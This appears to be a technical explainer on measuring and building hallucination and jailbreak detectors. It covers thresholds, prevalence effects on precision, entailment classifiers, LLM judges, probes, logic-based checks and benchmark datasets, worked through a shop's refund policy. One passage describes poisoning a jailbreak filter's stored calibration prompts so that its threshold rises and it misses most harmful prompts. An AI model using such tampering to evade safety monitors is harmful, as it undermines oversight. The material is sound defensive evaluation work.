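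The judge catches at least 90% of the jailbreaks if the developer accepts false alarms on about 3% of harmless conversations, a rate implied by its precision of 0.968. It most likely gave its top score to more than 1% of the harmless conversations, so no usable threshold could keep false alarms within the 1% limit.

Testers also need a rule for recall targets that fall between the recalls of two thresholds. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses the threshold with the lowest recall that meets the target. Under such a rule, the same threshold can be used for several targets. One of the hallucination judges OpenAI tested has a precision of 0.785 at recalls of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, probably because one threshold with a recall of at least 0.95 was used for all three.

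One remedy is to use the probability the model assigns to the label "Unsafe" instead of asking it for a number. Chegini and colleagues compared the two methods on QwQ-32B without reasoning, using three sets of safety examples. At a 1% false positive rate, recall on the unsafe texts was zero on all three sets with stated confidence, and 20.0%, 10.6% and 7.4% with label probabilities. The two methods generally ranked the texts in a similar order, so the researchers attribute the difference to the stated numbers being too coarse.

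### From the test set to live traffic

Recall is calculated from bad answers only, and the false positive rate from good answers only. Neither changes if a test set contains more of one kind. Precision does, because it compares the number of bad answers flagged with the number of good ones flagged. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) gives the formula:

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

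The calculation is easier with odds. Dividing precision by its complement gives:

precision / (1 − precision) = prevalence / (1 − prevalence) × recall / false positive rate

OpenAI reports a precision of 0.806 at a recall of 0.80 for its default hallucination judge, on a test set where half the statements were hallucinations. Because the odds of a hallucination in that set are 1 to 1, recall divided by the false positive rate is 0.806/0.194, or about 4.15. Multiplying 4.15 by the odds of a hallucination in live traffic estimates the odds that a flagged answer is a hallucination. The last two columns show the expected results for 10,000 answers, assuming a recall of exactly 0.80 and therefore a false positive rate of about 19%.

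| Prevalence | Odds of a hallucination | Odds × 4.15 | Precision | Hallucinations caught | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 4.15 | 81% | 4,000 | 960 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 1.04 | 51% | 1,600 | 1,540 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 0.22 | 18% | 400 | 1,830 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 0.04 | 4% | 80 | 1,910 |

At 5% prevalence, more than four in five flags are wrong, even though the detector is no worse than it was on the test set. To keep its precision at 81% with the same recall, it would need a false positive rate of about 1%.

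The gap is larger when a test set contains mostly bad examples. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a method for detecting AI agents' failures on airline and retail tasks. The agents failed in 87% of the test runs, and precision was between 0.97 and 0.99. At one threshold, recall was 0.632 and the false positive rate was 10%. The paper calculates that precision at that threshold would be 0.25 if 5% of runs failed, and 0.06 if 1% did.

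Prevalence can also vary within a test set. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) reports that 17.8% of RAGTruth's test items for question answering contain a hallucination, compared with 64.3% of those for turning structured data into text. A detector with our ratio of 4.15 on both tasks would have a precision of 47% on question answering and 88% on structured data. F1 would differ too, because its formula includes precision. These differences would not show that the detector was better at checking structured data.

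The calculation assumes that recall and the false positive rate are the same in live traffic as in the test, but they may differ. Test authors often write clear-cut errors, and a real model's errors may be subtler. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports a precision of 0.733 and a recall of 0.688 for a guardrail on a small set of handwritten examples, and warns against treating these as rates for real traffic.

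A company can measure live precision with fairly little work by having staff read a sample of the flagged answers. Recall takes much more work to measure because staff must also find the hallucinations that the detector missed. At 1% prevalence, 300 randomly chosen answers would contain about three hallucinations, too few to estimate recall. Staff would have to read about 10,000 answers to find 100 hallucinations.

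### Whole answers, sentences and exact words

A detector's score also depends on what counts as one item. In the shop's draft, "You have 30 days from delivery, and return postage costs $5," the labellers mark "30 days" as unsupported, while a detector highlights "You have 30 days from delivery".

If the testers score whole answers, this is a true positive and the detector gets full credit. If they score spans, the exact stretches of text that are wrong, they compare characters. The detector highlighted 30 characters, of which 7 were in the labelled span, so its recall is 100%, its precision is 23% and its F1 is 0.38. Had the labellers marked "30 days from delivery" instead, the same highlighting would have an F1 of 0.82. Labellers can reasonably disagree about where an error starts and ends, so some of the mistakes in a span score may only reflect where they drew the boundaries.

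A detector's F1 can differ greatly depending on whether whole answers or spans are scored. *LettuceDetect* (2025) describes a model that marks unsupported text, and reports its F1 on the RAGTruth test data as 79.22% for whole answers and 58.93% for spans.

Scoring individual sentences gives different results from scoring whole answers. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of supported sentences, and the guardrail blocks any answer with a flagged sentence, an answer made up of ten supported sentences has an 18% chance of being blocked (1 − 0.98¹⁰), assuming the errors are independent. Recall also tends to be higher on whole answers, because the detector has several chances to flag an answer that contains several unsupported sentences.

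Hallucinations also make up a smaller share of the scored items when the units are smaller. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) scored detectors on finding the word or part of a word where a hallucination begins. These starting points were 2.4% of the items in one test set. A simple baseline detector had an AUROC of 0.900 on that set, but the area under its precision-recall curve was only 0.330. Random guessing would get about 0.024 on the second measure, because its chance level equals the share of items that are positive. The detector was much better than chance, but its flags would still include many false alarms.

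Whole-answer scores matter most for a guardrail that blocks answers, while span scores matter most for one that highlights or removes the hallucinated part. A published F1 score is hard to use for either if it's unclear whether it was calculated over whole answers, spans, or some other unit.

### Choosing the threshold without the test answers

On the ten answers at the start of this section, the highest possible F1 is 0.75, at a threshold of 0.75. At a threshold of 0.5, F1 is 0.67. A company that wanted to advertise the detector could try every threshold on the labelled test set and publish the best result. But the best threshold depends partly on chance, such as the score C happened to get, and chance will affect a new set of answers differently.

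Choosing the threshold after seeing the test results can inflate a detector's measured accuracy. For example, a detector that gives random scores has a true balanced accuracy of 50%. If we test it on five bad and five good answers and then pick the threshold that works best on them, its measured balanced accuracy will average 65%. With 100 of each, it will still average about 54%.

The solution is to choose the threshold on separate data and then keep it fixed. *HalluScan* (2026), a hallucination benchmark, picks the threshold with the best F1 on a validation split, which is data reserved for such choices. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* sets its main threshold so that the detector flags 80% of the attacks in the training data. Recall on the test data can then differ from 80%, as it can after launch.

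According to Mozilla.ai's page *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, its guardrail library does not rank an F1 score at the best threshold against one at a threshold of 0.5, or compare scores from different versions of a dataset.

OpenAI's figure of 0.806 has a related problem. The company's scoring software calculates precision at each recall level from a single labelled dataset, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool*. The threshold that gives a recall of 0.80 therefore seems to have been chosen using the same statements that produced the figure. With 300 statements, this probably inflates the figure only slightly. A bigger problem for developers is that OpenAI lists no thresholds with these results, so those who use the suggested 0.7 don't know whether their recall will be near 0.80.

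The shop can set a threshold for a chosen false positive rate using only supported answers. It would run the detector on 1,000 answers that staff have confirmed are supported and choose a threshold that flags ten of them, which gives a false positive rate of about 1%. This requires no labelled hallucinations, although the shop would still need some to measure recall. Shire and Kim used this method on harmless prompts after their model updates, and it brought the false positive rate back to its target in all nine comparisons from the first phase of their study.

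The stored examples need protection from tampering, particularly for a jailbreak filter. If an attacker adds ten high-scoring harmful prompts to a set of 1,000 harmless ones, a threshold set to flag ten of the stored prompts will be at or near the scores of those ten. When Shire and Kim tried this, the detector flagged no more than 1.7% of harmful prompts.

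## How the detectors decide

Suppose a shop allows refunds for 14 days, but its chatbot drafts the reply "You have 30 days from delivery." Several kinds of detector could catch this false claim, and they differ mainly in what they compare it with.

| Detector | What it compares the claim with | What it works out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment classifier | Passages of the policy | How likely it is that a passage supports the claim |
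| LLM judge | The policy, placed in a prompt | A written verdict |
| Consistency check | Other answers from the same model | How often those answers disagree with the claim |
| Probe | The policy, as read by a second model | A probability based on that model's internal activity |
| Value matching | Numbers and names in the policy | Whether "30 days" appears there |
| Formal logic | Rules extracted from the policy | Whether the rules prove or disprove the claim |

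### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier is a small language model trained to estimate whether one text supports another. AlignScore, one of the detectors that NeMo Guardrails supports, is an example. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, describe how it scores an answer:

1. It splits the reference text into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words) and the answer into sentences.
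2. For every pair of a sentence and a chunk, it estimates the probability that the chunk supports the sentence.
3. It keeps the highest probability for each sentence.
4. It averages these across the answer.

For an answer with n sentences, the formula is:

score = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ p(chunk j supports sentence i)

Taking the maximum makes sense because a sentence needs only one passage to support it. Averaging is riskier, because true sentences can hide a false one. Suppose the chatbot writes a longer reply and the sentences get these scores:

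| Sentence | Highest support from any chunk |
| --- | --- |
| You can return an unused jacket for a refund. | 0.98 |
| You have 30 days from delivery. | 0.05 |
| Return postage costs $5. | 0.98 |
| You can exchange sale items. | 0.97 |
| You can't get a refund for sale items. | 0.97 |

The average is 0.79, so the reply passes a threshold of 0.7. The first three sentences alone would average 0.67 and fail, so the false deadline passes the check only because the reply also includes two true sentences about sale items.

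If the detector used the lowest sentence score instead, the reply would score 0.05 and fail. But then one misjudged sentence would be enough to block a good answer, and long answers give the classifier more sentences to misjudge.

AlignScore can misjudge simple details. Wang and colleagues at AWS gave it a passage saying the Blue Ridge Mountains reach about 2,000 ft. A sentence with "2,000 ft" scored 0.98, but the same sentence with "2000 ft" scored 0.02. In another test, misspelling Napoleon's wife Marie Louise as "Mari Louze" barely lowered the score. The researchers trained a new version on cleaner data that included altered names and numbers. It corrected both errors and raised the average AUROC on four test datasets from 0.796 to 0.831. A shop that uses AlignScore should check that "$5" and "$5.00" get similar scores.

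*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a classifier that checks each sentence separately. It scores the sentence against each document, keeps the highest score and counts the sentence as supported if that score is above 0.5. If the application acts on any unsupported sentence, "You have 30 days from delivery" would trigger the guardrail however many true sentences surround it.

The shop's original draft is harder because it puts the false deadline and the correct postage in one sentence. MiniCheck's training data prepares it for such cases. To make an example, GPT-4 took a fact and wrote two sentences that support it only in combination, then wrote one document containing both sentences and another with one left out. The first document supported the claim, while the second usually did not. The researchers also merged facts into longer claims and counted a claim as unsupported if any fact in it lacked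 support.

This training helps with claims that need several sentences of evidence. For example, "You can return it until 15 March" follows from a delivery date of 1 March and a 14-day limit. But MiniCheck assumes that a single document supports each true claim. If the delivery date is in the order record and the limit is in the policy, neither document is enough on its own, and the classifier may flag a correct answer. The application can avoid this by joining the two documents before the check.

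MiniCheck also checks each sentence on its own. A sentence like "It applies to sale items too" can't be checked without knowing what "it" refers to, so an application may need to rewrite such sentences first.

Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, makes a classifier called the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM). Its open version has only 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. It can score a whole answer at once or one claim at a time. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), which has several Vectara authors, compared the two approaches on four sets of summaries. For the claim-by-claim scores, Llama 3.3 70B first split the summaries into claims.

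| Classifier | Balanced accuracy, whole summary | Balanced accuracy, claim by claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HHEM-2.1-Open (110 million parameters) | 65.8% | 67.1% |
| AlignScore-large (355 million) | 58.3% | 65.2% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa (355 million) | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (7 billion) | 73.5% | 71.2% |

Splitting summaries into separate claims helped the three small classifiers and slightly hurt the large one. It also needs a language model more than 600 times the size of HHEM, which removes much of the reason for using a small classifier. The larger MiniCheck was more accurate on whole summaries than any small classifier was on separate claims, so it may be the better choice for a team that has the resources to run it.

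### LLM judges

The simplest LLM judge answers a yes/no question, as in NeMo's fact-checking rail. NVIDIA's sample prompt forbids the judge from using outside knowledge. Given the shop's draft, the judge should output "no", which doesn't show whether the deadline or the postage is wrong.

Splitting the answer into claims fixes this but can require many more checks. *MiniCheck* cites a collection of biographies of 110 to 150 words, each containing 26 to 41 separate facts. Checking every fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography.

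A judge can instead look for all the errors in a single pass. *Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge* describes the method Biswas and Vernier built for Datadog, which sells monitoring software. The judge lists every point where the answer and the reference text disagree, quotes both, and labels each disagreement as a contradiction or an unsupported claim. It can also withdraw an item by relabelling it as an agreement. Ordinary code then uses the list to determine whether to flag the answer.

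For the shop's draft, the list would pair "within 14 days of delivery" with "You have 30 days from delivery" and label the pair a contradiction. Datadog customers can choose to flag only contradictions. That setting would still catch the false deadline but would let through a promise of free gift wrapping, which the policy doesn't mention.

The judge first reasons in free text, and a smaller model then converts the result to the required format. Biswas and Vernier separate the two steps because strict formatting can interfere with a model's reasoning.

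Datadog compared its method with a prompt from Patronus AI, the company behind Lynx, using GPT-4o as the judge for both. On RAGTruth, Datadog's method had 83.3% recall and 78.8% precision, against 68.1% and 90.5% for the Patronus prompt. Datadog's F1 was higher on RAGTruth (0.810 against 0.777) but lower on a second test set (0.844 against 0.862). The results show that rewording the prompt can change a judge's behaviour about as much as moving a threshold. They don't show that Datadog's longer procedure is better overall, and they are a vendor's results for its own product.

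A judge may also make the same mistakes as the chatbot. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software company FlowX.AI, argues that both are language models and tend to accept whatever sounds plausible. A good judge would probably notice that "30 days" is wrong when the policy is three lines long, but it might miss the error in a forty-page contract where 30 days is the limit for some other kind of return.

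FaithJudge reduces such mistakes by showing the judge how people labelled other answers based on the same document. The prompt contains an article, summaries of it by other models, and people's notes on which parts are unsupported. The judge then grades a new summary of the article. Tamber and colleagues designed FaithJudge to compare how often different models hallucinate.

The researchers tested this on FaithBench, a set of 75 articles with ten human-labelled summaries each. The judge saw nine labelled summaries and graded the tenth. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% without the examples. Different models may well make the same mistakes about the same article, in which case the labelled summaries partly show the judge which errors to look for in the tenth.

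FaithJudge suits a few stable documents better than a large collection that keeps changing. A shop could use it for its returns policy by having staff label nine old replies, including one that wrongly promised 30 days, which would give the judge an example of that exact error. The judge would have no examples for a gift-card policy uploaded yesterday.

Even with the labelled examples, FaithJudge was inconsistent on claims that are true but missing from the source. It flagged 34 of the 84 FaithBench summaries whose only problem was such a claim. The 84.0% figure excludes these summaries.

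### Consistency checks

A consistency check needs no reference text. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) starts from the idea that a model's answers are stable when it has learned the facts and vary when it hallucinates. A model completing "Lionel Messi is a ..." will almost always produce "footballer". For "John Smith is a ...", many completions are plausible, and the output may change each time.

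SelfCheckGPT sends the model the same question again, with some randomness in how it picks words, and collects N new answers. The researchers used 20. In one version, an LLM then compares each sentence of the original answer with each new answer. A new answer that supports the sentence counts as 0, one that doesn't counts as 1, and an unclear result counts as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average:

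inconsistency of sentence i = (1/N) × Σₙ xᵢₙ

Suppose the shop's chatbot has no access to the policy. If 12 of the 20 new answers also give 30 days and 8 give some other deadline, the false claim scores 8/20, or 0.4. If all 20 give 30 days, the false claim gets the best possible score, 0.

The score estimates how likely another sampled answer is to contradict the first. If the model answers 30 days with probability q, the expected score for that answer is 1 − q, whether the true limit is 14 days or 30. Taking more samples gives a better estimate of q, but an error the model repeats consistently still gets a low score.

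NeMo's hallucination rail takes only two extra samples by default, so chance affects the result more. If q is 0.9, both samples repeat the false deadline 81% of the time. Even if q is 0.5, both repeat it 25% of the time. When both repeat it, the judge has no disagreement to detect. For a true claim with a q of 0.9, at least one sample differs 19% of the time, which could cause a false alarm.

Giving the chatbot the documents doesn't help if the search finds the old page with the 30-day limit, because every sample will probably repeat that limit.

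Regenerating answers also adds 5 to 10 times the original cost, according to Biswas and Vernier, which is one reason Datadog chose a judge instead.

### Probes that read a second model's hidden states

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these hidden states to predict, for example, whether an answer contains a hallucination.

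Earlier hallucination probes used the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. They can't work with a chatbot whose maker keeps its internals private, and they need retraining when the chatbot changes. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, avoid both problems by using a second model, which they call the observer:

1. The observer reads the reference text, the question and the finished answer. It doesn't write anything.
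2. The detector takes the hidden states for the answer's tokens from one of the observer's middle layers and averages them.
3. It puts the numbers on a common scale and compresses them into a list, x, of 512 numbers.
4. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability.

The last step is logistic regression:

P(hallucinated) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

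Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The researchers set both using 15,090 human-labelled answers from RAGTruth. For the shop's draft, the probe might return 0.85, but it wouldn't identify "30 days" as the problem because its score covers the whole answer.

The researchers tested four observers on another 2,700 RAGTruth answers, written by six models. They tested other detectors on the same answers, including LettuceDetect, an earlier tool by Kovács and Recski that marks unsupported words.

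| Detector | AUROC | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | Time per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniCheck (770 million parameters) | 0.663 | 0.577 | Measured on a different chip |
| Smallest observer, asked for a verdict | 0.661 | 0.239 | Measured on a different machine |
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.864 | 0.792 | 81 ms |
| Probe on the smallest observer (3 billion) | 0.879 | 0.738 | 60 ms |
| Probe on the largest observer (14 billion) | 0.894 | 0.763 | 198 ms |
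| Largest probe combined with LettuceDetect-large | 0.924 | 0.820 | At least 198 ms |

Probes on the observers' hidden states detected unsupported content better than the observers did when asked directly. The probes scored an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894, while the four observers' own verdicts scored 0.418 to 0.728. Rathmayr and colleagues treat the verdict scores as a minimum because they used a single prompt without adjusting it for each model. The probes also had the advantage of 15,090 labelled examples.

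Combining the probe with LettuceDetect worked best, probably because they miss different errors. The combined score is 0.45 times LettuceDetect's score plus 0.55 times the probe's. The researchers chose these weights using the test answers. With equal weights, AUROC hardly changes but F1 drops from 0.820 to 0.804. The 198 ms figure is calculated as if the two detectors run side by side without slowing each other down. In a trial on two chips in one machine, running them together took a third longer than it would have without any slowdown.

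The paper warns against comparing its main figures with those of earlier probes. Its 2,700 answers come from six models whose hallucination rates range from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral-7B. A detector can therefore raise its AUROC just by giving higher scores to answers that read like Mistral's. The largest probe's AUROC falls from 0.894 to 0.857, and the combined detector's from 0.924 to 0.896, when AUROC is calculated for each model separately and then averaged.

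LUMINA, an earlier method that uses the answering model's hidden states, was tested separately on GPT-4 and ChatGPT and scored 0.857. On answers from those two models, the new probe averages 0.818 and the combined detector 0.865. Rathmayr and colleagues do not claim an improvement over LUMINA, but their probe has the advantage of working without access to the chatbot's internals.

The same two models hallucinated in about 10% of their answers, and the probe's F1 on those answers fell to about 0.40 at a threshold of 0.5. A shop with a good chatbot will probably see a rate below 10%, so it would have to set its own threshold. All six models date from 2023, and newer models may make subtler errors.

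The shop could switch to a new chatbot without retraining the probe, but it would have to train a new probe if it changed the observer. Even loading the same observer at a different numerical precision reduced AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16.

### Matching values

Some errors can be found without a language model. Răduță and colleagues describe checks for software that copies details from documents such as invoices. The checks search the source for each copied value, first for an exact match and then for a close one. They also test whether the value appears near an expected label, such as "Total:", and whether the line items add up to the total.

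The shop's draft mentions "$5" and "30 days", but only "$5" appears in the policy, so a simple search flags the deadline. The search would give the same result every time, however plausible the sentence sounds.

But the search can flag correct text and miss errors. It would flag "two weeks", even though that means the same as "14 days". If the policy also said "Exchanges take up to 30 days", the search would find "30 days" and miss the false refund deadline. Looking for a nearby label helps with invoices, where the label is usually next to the number, but it helps less with ordinary prose, where the relevant word could be anywhere in the paragraph.

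### Turning a policy into logic

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks test whether an answer follows from a set of rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes the process. The customer uploads a document, and a language model turns it into variables and rules. For the shop, the variables could be the number of days since delivery, whether the item is unused, whether it was in the sale, and whether the customer can have a refund. The rules could be:

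- If the item is unused, was not in the sale and arrived no more than 14 days ago, the customer can have a refund.
- If the item arrived more than 14 days ago, the customer can't have a refund.
- If the item was in the sale, the customer can't have a refund.

The service stores these in a formal language, in which the rule for late returns might look like this:

`(=> (> daysSinceDelivery 14) (not refundAllowed))`

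Suppose a customer asks on day 20 whether they can return an unused, full-price jacket, and the chatbot replies, "Yes, you have 30 days." Several language models separately translate the exchange into premises (unused, full-price, day 20) and a claim (refund allowed). A solver, a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true together, then checks the translation against the rules. It finds that the claim breaks the rule for late returns, so the service reports the answer as invalid and names the rule.

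The policy needs a rule for late returns because the rule about the first 14 days doesn't cover day 20, even though a person reading "within 14 days" assumes that day 20 is too late. Without the late-return rule, the solver could neither prove nor disprove the claim. Someone at the shop should look for such gaps before using the policy.

The main results are:

| Result | What it means | Example from the shop |
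| --- | --- | --- |
| VALID | The rules and premises prove the claim | "Yes" to a refund for an unused, full-price jacket on day 10 |
| INVALID | The rules and premises disprove the claim | "Yes" to a refund on day 20 |
| SATISFIABLE | The claim could be true or false | "Yes" to a refund for an unused coat on day 10, without mentioning whether it was in the sale |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises contradict each other or the rules | The customer describes the jacket as both unused and worn |
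| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The translating models disagree too much | The jacket arrived "a couple of weeks ago" |

The SATISFIABLE result can reveal omissions that a groundedness check misses. If the chatbot promises a refund without mentioning the exception for sale items, the service can return one scenario in which the promise is true and another in which it is false. The chatbot could then ask whether the coat was a sale item.

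AWS states that the solver's result is sound if the translation is correct, but language models produce the translation and may make errors. The service gives each translation a confidence score, which is the share of the models that agree on its meaning, but models that agree can still be wrong. In June 2026, AWS added a tool that rewrites variable descriptions to reduce ambiguous translations.

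A VALID result also covers only what the variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." The service might approve this if no variable records whether the note is fake. According to the same page, the service supports only US English and can't check an answer while it is streaming. It also reports its findings without blocking anything, so the application has to decide what to do with them.

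### Where the 99% figure comes from

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The launch blog post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), calls this "verification accuracy" but describes no test behind the number. AWS repeated the claim in June 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

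The closest published result comes from AWS staff and university researchers. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) reports "soundness" above 99%. An earlier version (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) came out three months after the launch, so the paper is probably linked to the advertised figure, but this is not certain.

Soundness in the paper is 1 minus the share of all decisions that wrongly approved an answer. The researchers checked 563 answers three times each, which gave 1,689 decisions:

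| | Approved as VALID | Not approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 | 1,131 |
| Incorrect answers | 10 | 548 | 558 |

The service made 10 wrong approvals, so its soundness was 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. But a detector that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%, and the service approved only 14.9% of the correct answers. Only 42.4% of all its decisions were right.

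If we count every unapproved answer as flagged, the service caught 98.2% of the bad answers but also flagged 85.1% of the good ones. A chatbot that blocked every flagged answer would be almost useless. The service approved only 14.9% of the good answers in this test, far below the claimed "99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" if that claim is taken literally.

Other detectors made more correct decisions on the same answers but also approved more bad ones. SelfCheckGPT was right 83.8% of the time but wrongly approved 118 answers, and MiniCheck was right 78.0% of the time but wrongly approved 195. An and colleagues argue that a bank or hospital should prefer fewer wrong approvals, because the application can revise a rejected answer or pass it to a person. That is reasonable if staff can handle the volume, but in this test they would have had to handle about nine in ten answers.

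The test is hard to apply to a real shop for two reasons. Nobody had corrected the automatically generated rules, which probably lowered the approval rate. The researchers also made most of the bad answers by altering correct ones, for example by removing a condition, and a chatbot's own mistakes may differ.

Correcting the rules by hand helped in a small test with an airline's refund policy. It raised the share of correct answers approved from 25.0% to 45.5% and removed both wrong approvals, but it took several hours. The policy began with a rule that passengers who didn't travel get no refund, then listed exceptions such as being denied boarding. The automatically generated rules contradicted each other because they didn't treat these cases as exceptions.

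Sending the service's explanations back to the chatbot also helped. On policies from six businesses, the share of answers approved rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds of revision. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, so several rounds could keep a customer waiting for most of a minute.

### When the claim is a tool call

An agent can also hallucinate in a tool call, which it writes to use other software. A tool call consists of a function name and the values to use, called arguments. The shop's agent might write `issue_refund(order="4471", amount=80)`. This call implies that the function exists, that order 4471 is the customer's, that $80 is the right amount, and that the policy allows the refund.

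Different checks catch different errors:

| Error | Example | What to compare the call with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented function | `extend_return_period`, which the shop's software doesn't have | The list of available functions |
| Missing or malformed argument | An amount of "eighty" | The format each function requires |
| Unsupported value | A refund of $80 for a jacket that cost $60 | The order record |
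| Forbidden action | A refund for a jacket that arrived 20 days ago | The returns policy |

Ordinary code can catch the invented function and the malformed amount with certainty. Value matching works better on the $80 than on prose, because the argument already has a label and the order record has a field for the price. An entailment classifier trained on sentences is poorly suited to a line of code, unless the application first rewrites the call as a sentence.

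The forbidden refund is harder to catch because every argument in the tool call may be correct. The check has to combine the delivery date with the policy, a task well suited to formal logic. *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, to verify a tool call before the agent makes it.

A check on a tool call should compare the call with the original records, not the agent's notes about them. If the agent misreads $60 as $80 and writes that down, a call using $80 will match the notes even though it is wrong.

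## Labelled test sets and what detectors score on them

To score a hallucination detector, testers need answers that someone has already sorted into good and bad. They get the bad ones in three main ways, shown here with the shop's 14-day refund policy:

| Method | Example of a bad answer | Typical errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altering a correct answer | "You have 41 days from delivery." | One wrong number or name in a text that is otherwise right |
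| Writing a false statement by hand | "The shop never gives refunds." | Clear contradictions that stand on their own |
| Marking errors in real model answers | "You have 14 days, and we'll email you a prepaid label." | Plausible additions, overstatements and mixed-up details |

Testers know the labels in advance when errors are written by hand or made by altering text, so they can build these test sets with little work. Labelling real answers takes far more work because people have to compare every answer with its source, including the many that turn out to have no errors.

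### Are planted errors easier to catch?

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Amazon staff, describes two ways to have a language model do the altering. Testers can hide a few words of a text and have the model fill the gaps, or prompt the model to give a wrong answer. Both methods can produce bad labels, because the model may fail to hallucinate when told to, and the supposedly good answers may contain errors that nobody planted.

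Planted errors may also leave traces that real ones don't. Chen and colleagues compared HaluEval, in which GPT-3.5 wrote wrong answers on request, with two sets of natural errors: the question-answering part of RAGTruth and their own TRIVIA+. They fine-tuned a small model, Mistral-7B, as a detector and also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an LLM judge, without training it for the task. The false positive rates below are calculated from the paper's precision, recall and accuracy.

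| Test set | Detector | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HaluEval (errors on request) | Fine-tuned | 99.3% | 0.1% | 0.996 |
| HaluEval (errors on request) | LLM judge | 87.2% | 24% | 0.825 |
| RAGTruth questions (natural errors) | Fine-tuned | 70.0% | 9% | 0.671 |
| RAGTruth questions (natural errors) | LLM judge | 85.6% | 20% | 0.617 |
| TRIVIA+ (natural errors) | Fine-tuned | 77.2% | 30% | 0.663 |
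| TRIVIA+ (natural errors) | LLM judge | 82.1% | 29% | 0.694 |

The fine-tuned detector was nearly perfect on HaluEval but much worse on natural errors, the ones a chatbot makes without being told to. It had probably learned how GPT-3.5 writes when instructed to give wrong answers, which doesn't help it detect natural errors. When the researchers mapped the answers by similarity, HaluEval's wrong answers were separate from the correct ones, while the natural errors were mixed in with correct answers.

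The judge, by contrast, caught about the same share of errors in HaluEval and RAGTruth, with slightly fewer false alarms on RAGTruth. Its F1 still fell from 0.825 on HaluEval to 0.617 on RAGTruth, because half of HaluEval's answers contain errors, compared with only about 18% of the answers in RAGTruth's question-answering test set. The drop in F1 therefore doesn't show that natural errors were harder for the judge to detect.

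This may not hold for other untrained detectors. SelfCheckGPT, the consistency check, flagged about 11% of good answers on HaluEval but over 70% on RAGTruth. Some detectors do badly even on planted errors. Shelf, which sells knowledge-management software, tested Microsoft's groundedness service on deliberately wrong answers, and the service caught only 35.2% of them.

### RAGTruth

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is probably the most widely used collection of real answers with hand-marked hallucinations. Its 17,790 answers come from giving 2,965 prompts to each of six models from 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2 and Mistral-7B.

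| Task | Reference text | Answers | Share with a hallucination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answering everyday questions | Three passages from web searches | 5,934 | 29.1% |
| Describing a restaurant or bar | Yelp's structured data and up to three customer reviews | 6,198 | 68.6% |
| Summarising news | CNN and Daily Mail articles, plus more recent news | 5,658 | 29.8% |

Two people independently marked the exact words in each answer that the source text did not support. They also recorded whether each marked span contradicted the source or added to it, and whether the problem was evident or subtle. In one example, the source recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and says the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The model wrote that the best pictures come between 20 and 32 weeks. The labellers marked this as an evident conflict, although both numbers appear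 in the source.

Some of the labelling rules are debatable. Details missing from the source data count as hallucinations even if they may be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. If the Wi-Fi field in Yelp's data is blank and the model writes that there is no Wi-Fi, that also counts, because a blank doesn't mean "no". Niu and colleagues gave both kinds an extra tag, so testers who disagree with these rules can leave them out.

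Testers usually count a whole answer as a hallucination if it contains even one marked span. Chen and colleagues call this standard practice and do the same for TRIVIA+. Under this rule, a 160-word description with one wrong remark about Wi-Fi counts the same as one that is invented throughout. Other rules are possible, and Agnimo and colleagues scored the same RAGTruth answers several times, counting any marked span, only contradictions, only unsupported additions, or only answers with both.

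In the original tests, GPT-4 Turbo as a judge had a recall of 97.9% and a precision of 46.9%. On the restaurant descriptions, its recall was 100% and its precision was 64.3%, the same as the share of those test answers that contain a hallucination. It must therefore have flagged practically every description, yet its F1 on that task was 78.3%.

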